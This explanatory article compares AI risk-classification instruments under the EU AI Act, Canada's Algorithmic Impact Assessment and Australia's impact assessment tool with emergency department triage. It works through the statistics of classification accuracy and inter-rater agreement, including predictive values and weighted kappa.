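# How reliable are quick questionnaire-based risk classifications of AI systems?

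## How hospitals and AI rules sort cases quickly

Risk classification sorts artificial intelligence (AI) systems into a few tiers by the harm they could do, with heavier duties for the higher tiers. Lawmakers, public agencies and AI companies all do it, often using a short tool such as a questionnaire, a list of uses, a scoring sheet or a threshold. We call any such tool a tiering instrument, and the person or program that applies it to a case the rater.

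A thorough audit might show whether an AI system is dangerous, but no regulator or company can audit every system, so they use tiering instruments to decide which ones to audit. The rater works from facts that are easy to collect early on, such as what the system is for and who will use it. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that classification under the European Union's AI Act also determines a company's compliance burden and, in some cases, whether anyone may use the system at all.

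The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a consultancy's summary, explains that one way a system can be classed as high-risk is if its intended purpose falls within a use case listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer interpretations and practical examples so that companies and authorities apply the rules uniformly.

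In a scored questionnaire, each answer earns points, and the total determines the tier. Canada's federal government uses one, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for automated decisions in its own departments. For the most powerful general-purpose models, developers and lawmakers tend to use thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of measured or estimated ability, for example at finding security holes in software, at which stricter safeguards apply. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, which serves as a stand-in for the model's ability because a developer can work it out before any testing.

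All of these instruments have too little information to work with. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, worked with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security to develop several frameworks for classifying AI systems. It concluded that classifying a system's technical characteristics takes more information than is typically available. Emergency departments have also had to sort patients with limited information for decades, and researchers have spent much of that time measuring how well they do it.

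### The Emergency Severity Index, step by step

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency when they arrive. The standard scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, conceived in 1998. It has five levels, and level 1 is the most urgent. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 70% of US emergency departments use the ESI. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives a figure of 94%, based on a more recent survey.

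In the current version, the nurse works through four decision points, A to D, in order. In one of the handbook's practice cases, a caregiver brings in a 15-month-old with a poor appetite, a low-grade fever and diarrhea. The toddler has no medical history, takes no medication and is sitting quietly on the mother's lap.

At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, defibrillation, a blood transfusion or an emergency drug like epinephrine. If so, the patient is assigned to level 1 and the sorting ends. Diagnostic tests do not count, even urgent ones such as a brain scan for a suspected stroke. The toddler does not need a lifesaving intervention.

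At decision point B, the nurse considers danger that has not yet arrived, looking for a condition that could easily deteriorate, new confusion or lethargy, or severe pain or distress. Any of these can put the patient in level 2. Typical cases are chest pain that suggests a heart problem and a fever in someone on chemotherapy. This step requires a good deal of judgement. If a patient rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or more, the nurse must consider level 2 but doesn't have to assign it. Someone with an injured limb and a score of 10 can wait if nerves and blood supply are intact, but someone with equally severe pain from kidney stones should not. Nothing in the toddler's story or appearance points to level 2 so far.

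At decision point C, the nurse turns from danger to workload and predicts how many different types of resource the patient will use before staff can decide on discharge, admission or transfer. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. A blood count and a urine test make one resource, because both are laboratory tests, but a blood count and a chest X-ray make two. Intravenous fluids count as a resource, but pills do not. The handbook provisionally places a toddler who may be dehydrated in level 3, because the child could well need both laboratory tests and intravenous fluids.

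At decision point D, the nurse checks that provisional answer by comparing heart rate, breathing rate and, where breathing may be a problem, blood oxygen with limits for the patient's age. Between the ages of one and three, the limits are 140 heartbeats and 40 breaths a minute. The toddler looked calm enough to wait, but the readings are 158 and 42, so the nurse moves the child up to level 2, near the front of the queue. The only new information was these two readings, which take about a minute to collect.

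Even here, the nurse has to decide whether to change the level. The Emergency Nurses Association also describes a 34-year-old with abdominal pain whose heart rate is 102, just over the adult limit of 100. Her other signs are normal, and she stays in level 3. Another patient is a 72-year-old with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite. The recommended level is 2 because the steroids she takes could be hiding a serious infection, even though her low blood oxygen is usual for her and her lung disease could also explain her fast pulse and breathing. Two nurses who know the limits well could still disagree about either patient.

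The level should also describe only the patient. In crowded departments, nurses had gradually started choosing levels based on how many beds were free, and the association removed two questions from decision point B in version 5 partly to stop this. A reviewer with a long backlog of AI systems would face much the same temptation to let workload influence the level.

### Why triage is a useful comparison

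Triage shares the features that make AI risk tiering hard. It is fast. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* (van Veen and Moll, 2009) describes an initial assessment of 30 to 60 seconds in a crowded department. Nurses follow written rules that still need interpretation, and they decide on partial information, before the tests that would settle the matter. Triage is meant to put large numbers of people in order quickly, and *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) stresses that it is not expected to diagnose every threatening condition.

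Triage has a record of published evaluations, which AI tiering mostly lacks. Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, found 66 studies that compared triage decisions with some measure of patients' real urgency. The studies covered 33 triage systems, but 25 of these had only one published evaluation, so only a few well-known scales have been evaluated repeatedly. The ESI had the most evaluations. Wandl and colleagues later pooled 27 studies of the ESI, with 510,777 patients, and Sax and colleagues examined more than five million visits to 21 Californian hospitals. The AI Act, by contrast, will not take full effect until 2028.

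The main weakness in the evidence on hospital triage is that no test shows how urgent a patient's case truly was. Researchers instead use outcomes they can count, such as death in the emergency department or admission to intensive care. These proxies are reasonable but imperfect. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need treatment within minutes and go home the same day, and a study that measured urgency by intensive care admission would count that patient as not urgent.

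### Agreement and accuracy

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same case the same tier. Researchers usually correct it for matches expected by chance, often with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Measuring accuracy, unlike agreement, requires checking the assigned tier against a reference standard, which is the best available judgement or outcome.

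If two raters put the same system in different tiers, at least one of them is wrong, so poor agreement limits how accurate the raters can be as a group. Raters can also agree on the wrong tier, so good agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy.

In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (2015), Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues gave 69 triage nurses in four Swiss hospitals 30 written cases from an earlier ESI handbook, which listed the correct level for each. The nurses agreed well with one another (a chance-corrected score of 0.78), but only 59.6% of their answers matched the handbook's. For a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and a fever, the handbook's answer was level 1, and only one of the 69 nurses chose it.

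The 68 nurses may not have been wrong about that patient. Jordi and colleagues suspected that the text was ambiguous about whether the need was immediate. If so, the reference standard may be at fault. Another case described bleeding in the gut, but the German translation described the colour of the patient's stool with an expression that German speakers use for normal stool, so every nurse read the same misleading sentence. The researchers also suggested that similar training may have taught nurses in different hospitals to make the same mistakes.

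The same thing can happen with AI systems, where raters often depend on the developer's description. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants but describes it as document search software. Five reviewers check a list that treats recruitment as a high-risk use, find nothing about document search, and all agree on the low tier, which is wrong. Adding more reviewers who rely on the same description would not help.

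Those reviewers have under-classified the tool, meaning they placed it in a lower tier than the reference standard does. Over-classification is the opposite error. For patients, the corresponding terms are undertriage and overtriage. Undertriage delays treatment for seriously ill patients. Overtriage can delay it indirectly. Van Veen and Moll note that if too many patients with minor problems receive a high priority, the urgent ones may wait longer.

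### Sorting 1,000 AI systems

To count these errors, researchers generally group the tiers into two. With the ESI, they usually treat levels 1 and 2 as high urgency and levels 3 to 5 as low. This loses some detail, but van Veen and Moll consider that acceptable because confusing level 1 with level 2 matters less clinically than placing a level 2 patient at level 3 or below.

A few proportions describe how an instrument with two tiers performs. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) defines them for medical tests, and the same definitions apply to AI systems. Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk cases that the instrument places in the high tier. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases that it keeps out of the high tier. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly high-risk. Predictive value is the chance that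 a case placed in a tier belongs there.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems are truly high-risk, and an instrument has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. These numbers are hypothetical but similar to those in emergency care. Wandl and colleagues report that about 10% of emergency patients are critically ill, and their pooled estimates of the ESI's sensitivity and specificity for intensive care admission were both close to 80%.

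| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | All systems | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in the high tier | 80 | 180 | 260 | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% |
| Placed in the low tier | 20 | 720 | 740 | 720 ÷ 740 = 97.3% |
| All systems | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |
| Share placed correctly | 80% (sensitivity) | 80% (specificity) | 80% | |

The instrument correctly flags 80 of the 100 high-risk systems and misses 20. It also flags 180 systems that are not high-risk, so only 31% of the systems in the high tier belong there. This surprises many people who hear "80% accurate". It happens because systems that are not high-risk outnumber high-risk ones nine to one, so wrongly flagging a fifth of them produces more flags than correctly flagging four-fifths of the high-risk systems. In the low tier, 2.7% of systems are there by mistake.

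Before anyone applied the instrument, each system had a 10% chance of being high-risk. Being placed in the high tier roughly triples that chance, and being placed in the low tier cuts it by about three quarters. This helps in deciding where to send auditors, but it is a weak basis for judging any single system, and the low tier still contains the 20 high-risk systems that the instrument missed.

The share of all systems placed correctly is the least useful number in the table. A rater who put all 1,000 systems in the low tier would place 900 correctly, compared with the instrument's 800, but would find none of the dangerous ones.

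Predictive values also shift with the base rate, even if the instrument stays exactly the same. As a formula, with each term written as a fraction:

predictive value of the high tier = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The 31% would fall to about 4% if only 1% of systems were truly high-risk, and rise to 73% if 40% were. Validation studies can resemble the 40% scenario because test sets tend to contain more serious cases than real life does. Of the 30 cases that the Swiss nurses rated, 12 (40%) belonged in the two most urgent levels. An instrument that looks trustworthy on a set like that could produce mostly false alarms on ordinary systems.

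Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable when the base rate changes, at least for practical purposes, but both change when the cut-off moves. Their example is a blood measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men, 499 of whom had clinically significant cancer according to a biopsy. At a cut-off of 0.08, the measure caught 98% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 16% of the other men. Raising the cut-off to 0.15 cleared 57% of them but lowered sensitivity to 72%. Whoever sets the score that puts an AI system in a questionnaire's high tier makes the same trade-off, whether or not they have calculated it.

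## How AI risk questionnaires turn answers into a tier

Suppose a public agency buys a hiring tool that compares each applicant's CV with the job description, scores their suitability and shows recruiters a ranked list. The recruiters can overrule the ranking, and they choose whom to hire. The European Union would classify this tool with a list of rules, Canada's federal government with a point score, and the Australian government with a table that combines likelihood and consequence.

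In all three designs, the rater usually works for an organisation that wants to sell or use the tool, and a higher tier means more work for that organisation. A triage nurse may feel pressure from a crowded waiting room but is not rating a product that their employer wants to launch.

### Rule lists: the EU AI Act

A rule list is a series of yes-or-no questions in which a single answer can determine the tier. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

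The first route covers products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of one of these products, such as a medical device, and the product needs an independent check before sale. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The ranking tool is not part of any such product, so this route does not apply to it.

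The second route is the list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control. A system in one of these areas qualifies as high-risk by this route only if its purpose matches a listed use. One of those uses is recruiting or selecting people, in particular by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates. The ranking tool clearly matches, and the European Commission gives a nearly identical tool as an example of a high-risk system. The tool matches even though recruiters can overrule its ranking, because human involvement does not change its purpose.

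Article 6(3) then offers a way out. The provider, which is the company that develops the system or puts its name to it, can exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by flagging errors in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the original judgement without proper human review.
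- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files before someone assesses them.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example by predicting how well they will do a job. Ranking applicants is profiling, and it is also an evaluation, which goes beyond a procedural or preparatory task. Either fact rules out the exemption, so the ranking tool is high-risk.

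The provider works through these steps itself. If it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept both duties in 2026 but reduced the information that providers must register. National authorities can ask for the assessment, overturn it and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, the lawyer Wesley Horion describes self-assessment as a deliberate choice to reduce administrative burdens, not a loophole. But the provider has a financial reason to prefer the lower tier, and an authority may never review the assessment.

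The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems in May 2026. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of the final version by early December. Like the draft, it will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

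Lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research counted only one finished standard for these systems by October 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that installs the ranking tool today could therefore use it for more than three years before the duties apply.

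Errors in a rule list come from its undefined terms. Nobody can measure whether a task is "narrow" or whether a system "materially influences" a decision. In the Commission's example, a tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter specifies the tasks and qualifications, but high-risk if the tool chooses the qualifications itself. Two careful raters could disagree about a tool that suggests two extra qualifications for the recruiter to accept or delete.

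The all-or-nothing questions cause a different kind of error. A system that meets one of the four conditions is exempt, and its provider does not have to assess separately how much harm it could do, even though the Commission acknowledges that some risks might remain. Annex III likewise does not put an unlisted use in the high tier, however dangerous it is, until the Commission amends the list. A tool that recommends vacancies to jobseekers could steer women towards lower-paid jobs whether an employment agency or the jobseekers themselves run it, but the list makes it high-risk only in the first case.

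A rule list spares raters from estimating probabilities. Two raters who agree on what a system is for should usually reach the same tier, and a company can work out its duties before it builds anything. The provider's reasons are also specific enough for an authority or a court to check. Because the list applies the heavy duties only to certain uses, most systems in the eight areas avoid them.

### Point scores: Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

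Canada's assessment is part of a directive that applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). So even the Canadian design begins with a yes-or-no question containing a term that needs interpretation. Someone applying for a government job is not obviously a "client", but we will assume that they are.

The current version of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps taken to reduce that risk (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*). A sample question in the Government of Canada's published code gives three points for "yes" and none for "no". The World Privacy Forum (2024) explains that the Secretariat sets a question's points by judging its significance relative to the other questions. For example, using personal data adds points.

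The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the points from the risk questions. This is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add up the points from the mitigation questions, which have a maximum of 77. If the total is at least 80% of that maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise, leave the score as it is.
3. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

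The table shows how the points divide among the six risk areas. The scores for the ranking tool are invented, because the real ones would depend on the agency's answers.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Ranking tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33 |
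| Total | 65 | 169 | 98 |

With 98 points out of 169, the tool scores 58% and lands in Level III.

That result is sensitive to the mitigation score. The 80% threshold is 61.6 points, so an agency with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction and an agency with 62 gets the full deduction. For the ranking tool, the deduction would lower the score from 98 to 83.3, or 49%, which is Level II. A single mitigation point can move the tool down a tier, although one more safeguard is unlikely to make that much difference to applicants. A single point can also change the tier at the cut-offs between levels. These cut-offs are slightly unclear, because 43 points is 25.4%, which falls between the published ranges for Levels I and II unless the percentage is rounded.

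Systems rated at lower levels receive less scrutiny. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed under an earlier version of the assessment, show a raw score of 30 and Level I for a tool that helps manage a backlog of claims. At that level, the directive required no peer review of the tool and no notice to the people affected.

Because points are added together, a low score in one area can also offset a high score in another. A system with the maximum score for impact, decision and algorithm and no points for anything else would have 75 points, or 44%, and would land in Level II, "moderate impact". No real system would score zero in all the other areas, but the example shows how much the level depends on them. The questions about data are worth 55 points, slightly more than the questions about the system's effects on people.

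The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells raters who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no credit, but it can understate risk when the unanswered question is about a risk. If the agency could not answer five risk questions worth three points each, perhaps because the supplier would not explain how the ranking works, the tool's score would fall from 98 to 83 and its level from III to II. The tool would get the higher level if the agency investigated it thoroughly enough to answer those questions.

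This matters most at the start of the design phase, when departments first complete the assessment and know least about the system. They must complete it again before the system goes into use, which gives them a chance to fill the gaps. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

Despite these problems, a point score has strengths. It draws on many facts, so one wrong answer rarely changes the tier unless the total is close to a cut-off. Four levels let the government match duties to risk more closely than a simple split between high-risk and other systems would. The questions and code are public, and departments must publish their results, so outsiders can check how a department reached its level. The process is also fairly quick. An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, with around 80 questions,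 takes at least 35 minutes, although gathering the information beforehand could take much longer.

### Likelihood-by-consequence tables: Australia

The Australian government's AI impact assessment tool relies more openly on the rater's judgement. For each of eight categories of risk, including discrimination, the rater judges how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, then looks up that combination in a table to find the risk rating.

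The government's guidance, *Inherent risk assessment*, tells raters to judge the system with only its existing or standard controls in place. They should consider misuse and system failure as well as normal use, and explain each rating in writing. The highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating. If raters are uncertain or disagree, they must choose the higher rating, whereas the Canadian rule for unknown answers leads to the lower one.

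Here is a simplified table, invented for this example:

| | Minor consequence | Moderate consequence | Major consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | High |
| Likely | Medium | High | High |

If the ranking tool unfairly places someone near the bottom, they could lose the chance of a job, so a rater might call the consequence of discrimination major. If the rater thinks discrimination is possible, its rating is high, and so is the overall rating, regardless of the other seven categories. If the rater thinks it is unlikely, the discrimination rating is medium.

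The tool is the same in both cases. Only the rater's guess differs, and a new tool has no track record to base that guess on. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes several biases that affect such guesses. People give too much weight to incidents that come easily to mind, stay too close to the first estimate they hear and tend to be optimistic about their own projects. Their employers often reward optimism too, because a high rating can delay a launch or require spending on safeguards. One rater might remember that Amazon's hiring system discriminated against women and choose "likely", while another with a deadline next month might choose "unlikely", and both could write a reasonable explanation.

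Using the highest rating prevents seven low ratings from cancelling out a high one, but it also gives the rater eight chances to overrate the system. Suppose all eight risks are low and the rater has a 5% chance of overrating each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one rating is too high is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The instruction to choose the higher rating when in doubt also raises ratings, so honest raters are likely to over-classify some systems. The rule offers little protection against under-classification when a system has only one serious risk. If that risk is discrimination and the rater underrates it, the other seven ratings won't correct the mistake.

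The strongest argument for this design is its flexibility. Raters can consider the particular agency and the people it serves, including unforeseen harms that a fixed list would leave out. Judging likelihood and consequence separately is also useful after the tier is settled. Murphy and Matthews point out that severe consequences show what needs the most protection, while a high likelihood shows where to focus on prevention. Reviewers can also challenge specific points in the written explanations.

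### Replacing guesses with observable facts

Murphy and Matthews propose breaking likelihood and impact down into 64 factors that raters can document or measure, instead of asking raters to guess the two. The factors fall into seven categories, such as data risks, model risks and third-party risks.

For the ranking tool, a rater would judge the likelihood of discrimination by checking whether anyone has tested the tool for bias, whether this is a new kind of use, how diverse the applicants are and how often similar incidents have happened before, instead of estimating it directly. They would judge the impact by how many people the tool affects and how hard it would be to correct a biased decision. Two raters with the same documents should find it easier to agree on these answers than on a single probability.

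Some of the framework's factors, such as a model's "interpretability level" or the difficulty of remedying harm, still require judgement. A newly built tool has no history of incidents, and a clean record might only mean that nobody has looked for any. The framework also adds the factors together, which raises the same questions as Canada's score, such as how much each factor should count and whether good answers should offset bad ones.

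Murphy and Matthews support their approach with research suggesting that people estimate more accurately when they break an uncertain question into parts. That research did not involve their 64 factors. Only a trial in which raters apply the factors to real systems could show whether the tiers are more consistent or more accurate, so it is safest to treat the framework as a proposal rather than a validated instrument.

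### If the tool only reformats CVs

In a variation of this case, the tool no longer scores or ranks applicants and only converts their CVs into a standard layout for recruiters to read. The agency, the supplier, the applicants and their personal data stay the same.

Under the EU rules, the tool moves from high-risk to exempt. It still handles job applications, but it no longer profiles anyone, and the European Commission regards converting file formats as a task that can qualify for the exemption. The provider must still say which of the four conditions applies, and the Commission's draft guidelines are not entirely consistent on this. The Commission treats changing the format of data as a narrow procedural task in one passage, and converting the format of job applications as a preparatory task in another. The tier is the same either way, but two providers with identical tools could register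 different reasons.

In Canada, the agency might decide that the tool does not support a decision and skip the assessment. If it does complete the assessment, the points for algorithm, decision and impact should fall sharply. The other 54 points stay, because the project, the supplier and the data have not changed. If the first group drops from 44 points to 9 in total, the new score is 63, or 37%, which puts the tool in Level II. If the ranking tool had received the mitigation deduction, both versions would be in Level II.

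Under the Australian design, the rating for discrimination might fall from high to low. If the rater had also judged a leak of applicants' personal data to be possible, with moderate consequences, that risk would be rated medium. The medium rating made no difference while discrimination was rated high, but it would now determine the overall rating.

| Design | Ranks applicants | Only reformats CVs | Answers that change |
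|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule list | High-risk | Exempt | Type of task; profiling |
| Canadian score (invented points, no deduction) | Level III | Level II | Algorithm, decision and impact |
| Australian table (invented ratings) | High | Medium | Likelihood and consequence of discrimination |

All three designs place the reformatting tool lower, which seems right, but by different amounts. The EU list removes it from the high tier because its purpose has changed. The other two still count the risk of handling thousands of people's personal data.

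The reformatting tool could also drop part of a CV with an unusual layout, and a recruiter might then reject a qualified applicant without seeing the missing section. A provider following the EU rules could miss this risk, because it only has to show that the task is procedural or preparatory. A rater using the Australian table could catch it, but only if they considered what happens when the conversion fails.

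The tier can also go out of date. If the agency later sets up the reformatting tool to work with a separate ranking tool, the Commission would treat the two as one system, and the exemption would no longer apply. Canadian departments would have to review their assessment after such a change. Under both sets of rules, someone has to notice that the original answers are no longer true.

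## How far raters agree, and how agreement is measured

The hiring tool's tier can depend on who fills in the form. To find out how often this happens, researchers have several raters classify the same cases independently and count how often they choose the same tier. The resulting percentage is easy to understand but can greatly overstate agreement.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters independently sort 100 AI systems into "high" and "not high".

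| | Rater B: high | Rater B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: high | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Rater A: not high | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 80 systems, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because each calls 85% of the systems "not high". If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "high" for 2.25% of systems (0.15 × 0.15) and "not high" for 72.25% (0.85 × 0.85), for a total of 74.5% agreement.

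Kappa removes this chance agreement. MedCalc's *Inter-Rater Agreement (Kappa)*, a page in a statistics manual, explains it as a proportion of the agreement that remains once chance is taken out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two raters, that is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22, which is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The score is low because most of the 80% agreement comes from systems that neither rater considered risky. Of the 25 systems in the table that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only five.

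Triage researchers often describe kappa values in words. On a widely used scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are only a convention and don't reflect the consequences for patients or the public when raters disagree.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the two raters had both said "high" for 40 systems and "not high" for another 40, and disagreed on the remaining 20, with each saying "high" for 10 of them, they would still agree on 80%, but kappa would be 0.60. If all 80 agreements had been on "not high", kappa would be −0.11, slightly worse than chance. In the doctoral thesis *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems*, van der Wulp therefore recommended plotting each kappa against the lowest and highest values it could have taken. Without that range, it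 is hard to compare the kappa of an agency that mostly assesses harmless office software with that of one that mostly assesses policing tools.

### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary (unweighted) kappa counts all disagreements equally. On a five-level scale, two nurses who choose levels 3 and 4 disagree as much as two who choose levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close. Linear weights reduce the credit by the same amount for each level of difference, while quadratic weights increase the penalty with the square of the difference, so near misses are penalized very little.

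| Levels apart | Unweighted credit | Linear credit | Quadratic credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula stays the same, with average credit in place of agreement. Suppose two nurses each sort the same 100 patients into five levels, with 20 patients in each level. They agree on 60 patients and are one level apart on the other 40, with ten disagreements at each of the four boundaries.

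- Unweighted: they agree on 60% against 20% by chance, so kappa is 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.50.
- Linear: their average credit is 0.90 against 0.60 by chance, so kappa is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.
- Quadratic: their average credit is 0.975 against 0.75 by chance, so kappa is 0.225 ÷ 0.25 = 0.90.

The nurses' decisions are identical in all three calculations, yet agreement goes from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

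Real data show much the same pattern. In *Evaluating implementation of the emergency severity index in a Belgian hospital* (2014), nurses who had just completed ESI training rated written cases and matched the handbook's answers 77.5% of the time. From the same answers, the researchers calculated a kappa of 0.72 without weights, 0.84 with linear weights and 0.92 with quadratic weights.

The highest of these figures obscures a serious problem. The nurses misplaced 37.8% of the level 2 cases, nearly always by giving too low a priority to patients who should not wait (undertriage). Because most such mistakes can be only one level off, quadratic weights barely penalize them. The researchers called the "good" agreement misleading.

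Van der Wulp and van Stel (2009), in *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*, proposed weighting disagreements by how serious the mistake is. Confusing levels 4 and 5 might change how long someone with a sprained ankle waits, while confusing levels 2 and 3 might leave someone with a heart attack in the waiting room. Linear and quadratic weights treat these mistakes as equal, and van der Wulp concluded that they give too much credit for mistriage. Using triage-weighted kappa instead substantially lowered the reported reliability of triage systems. In the Belgian study it was 0.79, below both standard weighted figures.

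A simplified scheme, not van der Wulp and van Stel's own, shows how this works. It keeps the linear weights but gives no credit when one nurse chooses level 1 or 2 and the other chooses level 3, 4 or 5. For the 100 invented patients, kappa drops from 0.75 to 0.70, because ten of the 40 near misses now count as complete disagreements. The drawback is that researchers have to decide which mistakes matter most, and if they decide differently, their figures can't be compared.

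Amir Mirhaghi, a nursing researcher, makes a broader criticism of weighted kappa in *Comment on Alquraini et al* (2015). The comment responds to a Saudi study of the five-level Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale that reported a kappa of 0.87, although the nurses agreed on only 52% to 61% of cases at each level. Mirhaghi argued that weighted kappa penalizes one-level disagreements too lightly and applies heavy penalties only to extreme ones, which hardly ever occur when most patients belong in the middle levels. The example of the invented nurses above supports the arithmetic, since 60% agreement produced a quadratic kappa of 0.90. Mirhaghi also suspected that nurses anchor on the middle levels and rarely move far from them, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the Saudi figures.

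A good argument for weighted kappa is that unweighted kappa treats all disagreements the same, even though nurses who are usually one level apart are more consistent than nurses who are often three levels apart. Whether a near miss deserves partial credit depends on what changes at the boundary between levels. *A New Interpretation of the Weighted Kappa Coefficients* notes that reporting guidelines recommend kappa-type statistics without saying which weights to use.

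For AI systems, the choice of weights doesn't matter when there are only two tiers, such as high-risk and other systems in the EU's rule list, because every disagreement is the same size. It does matter for Canada's four levels. With quadratic weights, two raters who chose Levels II and III would get 89% credit for agreement, even if that boundary determined whether anyone outside the department reviewed the system. Publishing the full table of who chose which tier would let readers apply their own weights.

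### More than two raters

Cohen's original kappa compares two raters, but a regulator might want to test 50. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and still works when some of them skip cases. It is calculated from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha's values mean the same as kappa's. The main difference is that alpha estimates chance agreement from all the ratings pooled together, whereas kappa uses how often each rater chose each category. For the two raters and 100 AI systems, alpha is about 0.22, almost the same as kappa, because both raters chose "high" equally often.

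The score of 0.78 for the 69 Swiss nurses was an alpha. For ordered tiers, alpha usually counts a near miss as a smaller disagreement, so the score should be compared with weighted kappas. Counting near misses this way helps explain how Jordi and colleagues could find good agreement among nurses who got four in ten answers wrong.

### What triage studies have found

*Reliability of the emergency severity index meta-analysis* (2015), also led by Mirhaghi, combined 19 studies from six countries and found a pooled estimate of 0.79 for the ESI. The confidence interval, from 0.787 to 0.795, is misleadingly narrow. The analysis mixed weighted and unweighted kappas, and the Belgian results show that the choice between them can alone change a figure by 0.20. It also combined results for nurses, doctors and experts, although the experts agreed more than the others.

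*Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* (Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues, 2011), a stricter review, reached a less favourable conclusion. It included only studies that reported agreement separately for each triage level. Ten studies qualified, none of them on the ESI. The reviewers rated nine as low quality, largely because it was unclear whether the nurses and patients resembled those in ordinary practice. Kappas ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The lowest came from comparing standard triage with computer-assisted triage, so it doesn't measure disagreement between nurses using the same method. The one study of better quality, which used a four-level scale and included 5,123 patients, found a kappa of 0.45.

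The largest group of raters in that review was 423 Swedish nurses, who each applied the Canadian scale to 18 written cases. *Emergency department triage* (2006) adds that they came from 48 emergency departments, 62% of those in Sweden. The nurses' unweighted kappa was 0.46. Swedish hospitals were using 37 different triage scales around that time, so many of the nurses were probably unfamiliar with the Canadian one.

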